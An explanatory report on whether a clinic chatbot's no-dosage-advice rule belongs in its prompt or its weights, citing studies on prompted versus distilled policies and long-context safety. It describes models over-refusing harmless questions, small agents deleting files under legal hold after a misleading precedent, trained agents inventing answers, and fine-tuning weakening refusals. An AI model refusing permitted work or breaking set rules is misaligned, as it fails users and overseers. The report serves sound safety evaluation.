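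The clinic then removes the rule from the prompt and asks dosage questions that it held back from training. These should include at least one kind that training never covered, such as doses for children. For comparison, the clinic also needs to ask the original model the same questions, with and without the rule. If none of 100 answers contains a dose, the model could still be giving doses about 3% of the time, so a few hundred questions would be better.

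The last test is whether the chatbot still answers harmless questions, because a model that sends every patient to the pharmacist, including those who ask about parking, would pass the dosage test. If the clinic compresses the model to 4 bits per weight for the reception computer, it should run both tests on the compressed version.

### Trained policies against prompted ones

Wu and colleagues compared stating a general safety policy in the prompt with training the same policy into the weights, using four small and medium-sized models. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they fully answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

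| Model | Harmful, no policy | Harmful, prompt | Harmful, weights | Harmless, no policy | Harmless, prompt | Harmless, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 92.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.1% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 94.8% | 71.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

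Training did better than prompting on both measures, but nearly all of its advantage on harmful requests comes from two of the four sets averaged, in which the requests were disguised. When the request was direct, every model complied less than 1% of the time, whether the policy was in the prompt or the weights. Patients who want to know how many tablets to take mostly ask directly, so a prompt may do nearly as well as training for the clinic while the rule is still in the context window.

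The results for harmless questions are harder to dismiss. A long policy in the prompt stopped the smallest model from fully answering almost a third of them. A single dosage rule might do less damage than a broad policy, but the clinic can't assume that.

The training method also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained the models to imitate ready-made safe answers instead of using distillation, the share of harmless questions they answered in full fell to between 67% and 82%. Qwen2.5 7B's score on competition mathematics problems fell from 53.4% to 40.4%, whereas with distillation it was 54.2%.

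A medical version of the experiment, with a policy taken from the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, is closer to the clinic's case. The average harmfulness of Qwen2.5 7B's answers fell from 1.75 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, and its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%. But developers already train models for much of what the principles cover, such as privacy and patient welfare, so a rule that forbids ordinary help, like the clinic's, may be harder to teach.

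Ye and colleagues tested the clinic's model, Llama 3.1 8B. A system prompt for answering medical exam questions raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 72.2%, and distilling the prompt raised it to 76.7%. For recognising hateful posts, accuracy was 70.7% without a prompt, 75.3% with one and 79.6% after distillation. It is odd that the distilled model did better than the prompted model it was trained to imitate. Training on thousands of similar questions probably helped, and at least in their experiments with mathematics and games, the researchers used the version with the highest test score, which inflates the trained models' results. Both prompts describe how to do a task well, and neither forbids anything.

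Wu and colleagues tested only single questions, as did Ye and colleagues in their system-prompt experiments, so these results don't show whether a model still follows a distilled rule at the fifteenth exchange. A rule trained into the weights can't drop out of the context window, but the conversation can still lead the model away from it. It is an open question whether a trained rule resists this better than a prompted one.

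The training is affordable. Wu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights in about 10 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The reception computer couldn't do this, but the clinic could rent a card for a day. Writing good test questions would probably take longer than the training.

### Rules that spread too far or not far enough

As the harmless questions show, a trained rule can cover too much. It can also cover too little, or the training can teach the model something the operator didn't intend.

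Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small models that guard a user's files and payments. A larger model in the cloud asks for a series of actions, such as deleting ten files, and the small model must refuse to delete any file under a legal hold. After correctly deleting a file whose hold a lawyer had lifted, the small model was more likely to delete the next file that was still on hold. Qwen3.5 4B broke the rule in 2 of 192 sessions without such a precedent and in 58 of 192 with one.

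The researchers trained adapters for eleven of the models on decisions by another model, Qwen3.8 27B, which rarely made this mistake. Each adapter used 2,808 examples and could be trained on consumer graphics cards. Unlike in context distillation, the model being trained keeps its usual prompt and history. After training, nearly 100% of sessions on new cases of the same kinds were free of violations, and the models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. This is better evidence than the single-question tests provide that training can hold up against a misleading history, at least over ten items.

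In two of the eleven models, the improvement did not clearly carry over to timesheets and work orders, two kinds of task that training hadn't included. Tian and colleagues found that when training left out the contrasting examples, in which deletion was correct, granite 4.2 8B stayed safe in only 42% of sessions, compared with 82% before any training. A badly chosen set of examples can therefore make a model less safe than it was before training, and an operator would discover this only by comparing it with the untrained model.

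The clinic's equivalent would be a pharmacist who allows the chatbot to read out the printed label for one medicine. The training questions should pair that case with one where the pharmacist hasn't given permission.

### Keeping the prompt as well

Leaving a rule in the prompt as a precaution after training it into the weights can make a model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts and hints, including system prompts for medical questions, into small models in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of the 14, putting the original text back lowered accuracy, and the models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it.

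This probably happens because distillation only trains the student's behaviour without the prompt, so nothing controls how the retrained student behaves with it. Wang and colleagues add a second training term that pulls the student's answers with the prompt towards its answers without it. This reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average, and required one extra calculation per training step.

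These were mostly questions with one right answer, so a dosage rule may behave differently. The clinic can find out by adding a fourth test condition that uses the adapter and keeps the rule in the prompt. It needs that result anyway, because in practice the prompt will be present for most of a conversation and may disappear halfway through an answer.

### Reading and changing a trained rule

An auditor can read the clinic's policy if it is in the system prompt, but not if it has been trained into the adapter's 13.6 million numbers. The clinic can keep the prompt it trained from as a record of what it meant to teach, but the model may have learned something different.

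Asking the model doesn't help much either. *Route to Remember* (2026) compares agents that store memories as text with agents that train them into their weights. When asked about something that had never come up, the text agents could check their lists and report that there was no entry. The trained agents invented answers, such as exact salaries and body weights, and gave different answers to the same question at different times. A chatbot with a trained dosage rule might also confidently describe a rule that the clinic never had. Reading a prompt doesn't prove that the model obeys it, so the auditor needs to test behaviour in either case, but with a prompt the auditor at least knows what to test.

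If the pharmacist's telephone number changes, correcting it in a prompt takes a minute. With context distillation, each new text needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a faster method, in which a network produces an adapter directly from a text, though the adapter still needs the same tests as one made by context distillation. The paper names safety prompts as prime candidates for this method, since they otherwise have to stay in the context window for as long as the model is in use.

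Small corrections can also erase earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained twenty facts into small models one after another. By the end, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was below 50%, even with varied training examples. *Route to Remember* suggests that rules of conduct may last longer than facts, because habits such as caution lasted much better in the weights than details did. Even so, a clinic whose policy changes should train a new adapter on the complete current policy instead of adding one correction after another.

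### Later training

Any later change to the weights can also weaken a rule trained into them. Suppose the clinic trains its dosage rule into a model, and a developer later trains the same model on old chats to make it sound friendlier. The model may then follow the dosage rule less reliably, even though the developer didn't intend to change it.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo further on popular collections of harmless instructions. Both models then complied with more harmful requests than before, although nothing in the new examples encouraged it.

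Newer work confirms the risk for models that a clinic might use, but the effect varies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), an adapter trained on school mathematics substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which training an ordinary adapter on harmless data raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. The data and settings evidently matter, and knowing that the examples are harmless is not enough to predict whether training will weaken or strengthen refusals.

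Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that training on 100 harmless examples could be enough to disrupt a model's refusals, while its general ability declined only mildly. An operator who checked only whether the chatbot still gave good answers would miss the loss. They also found that a few safety examples could restore the refusals, apparently because the model still represented the danger internally and had only lost the connection between that representation and its output. Adapters gave some protection, but less as the amount of training grew.

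The order of training also matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than before it. The clinic should therefore teach the friendly tone first and the dosage rule last, or mix dosage questions into any later training. In either case, it should repeat its tests after each round of training.

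All of these studies measured refusals that developers had trained in with large amounts of data. A rule that a clinic trained in with a few thousand examples could be more fragile, though I know of no study that tested this. Later training doesn't change the text of a system prompt, but the retrained model may follow it less, so a clinic that puts its rule there would also need to repeat its tests after retraining.

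### Trained refusals in long contexts

If training a rule into the weights made it reliable, trained refusals would hold at any context length. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LongSafety* with 1,543 harmful requests, each paired with a related document averaging about 5,400 words. They sent each request once before its document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. They also sent the requests alone for comparison.

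| Model and added instructions | Safe, request alone | Safe, with document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short reminder to be responsible | 95.0% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction to put safety first | 96.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, short reminder to be responsible | 85.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction to put safety first | 93.5% | 75.8% |

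The clinic's model had a larger drop in score than any of the other 15. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which requires two safe responses instead of one. If the document had made no difference and the two responses were independent, Llama would have scored about 55% (0.742 × 0.742), so the scoring explains only a minor part of the drop.

Lu and colleagues show one example from Claude 3.5 Haiku and one from Llama 3.1 70B in which the model complied when the harmful request came before the document and refused when it came after. They suspect that thousands of intervening words draw attention away from the request. Because these are only two selected examples, they don't show how common this behavior is.

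A document of that length has roughly 7,000 tokens, more than the clinic's window holds. A small window gives only partial protection, though, because the Llama models became steadily less safe as the accompanying text grew.

The lower rows of the table are the best evidence for prompts in this comparison. A few sentences in the prompt restored most of what the trained refusals had lost, without changing the weights, but they only work while they are in the context window.

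Refusals can also become more frequent in long contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four hosted models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10% while the results section gives half the original rate.

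More refusals don't necessarily mean more safety. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues think something other than safety training may have triggered some of the refusals. The longest contexts in the study are almost fifty times the size of the clinic's window, and none of the models would run on the clinic's computer. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a model will refuse at the same rate in a long context as it did in a short test.

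### Which rules belong where

A prompt uses a few hundred tokens. It can be as specific as the operator likes, anyone can read it, and a mistake takes minutes to fix. Training is worth the effort for rules that rarely change and apply to every conversation, especially if a model keeps breaking them when the prompt is missing.

| Rule | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write short, polite answers in plain English | Weights, if the clinic trains a model at all | The rule is stable, and a lapse does little harm |
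| Do not help with an obviously dangerous request | Weights, through the choice of model, with a reminder in the prompt | Developers have far more training data, but their refusals weaken in long contexts |
| Do not give dosage advice, refer to the pharmacist | Prompt, and also weights if tests show a benefit | One missing rule in one answer could hurt a patient |
| Opening hours, telephone numbers, this week's closures | Prompt | Details change often and fade from weights |
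| "Don't delete any yet" | Neither, the application should store it | It applies to one task and ends when the user lifts it |

If the clinic trains the dosage rule into an adapter, it should record which version of the policy each adapter implements. If it later decides that the chatbot may read out printed labels, a new line in the prompt saying so would conflict with the old adapter, which would still push the chatbot to refuse. The clinic would need to remove that adapter first, and patients would depend on the prompt alone until a new adapter had passed its tests.
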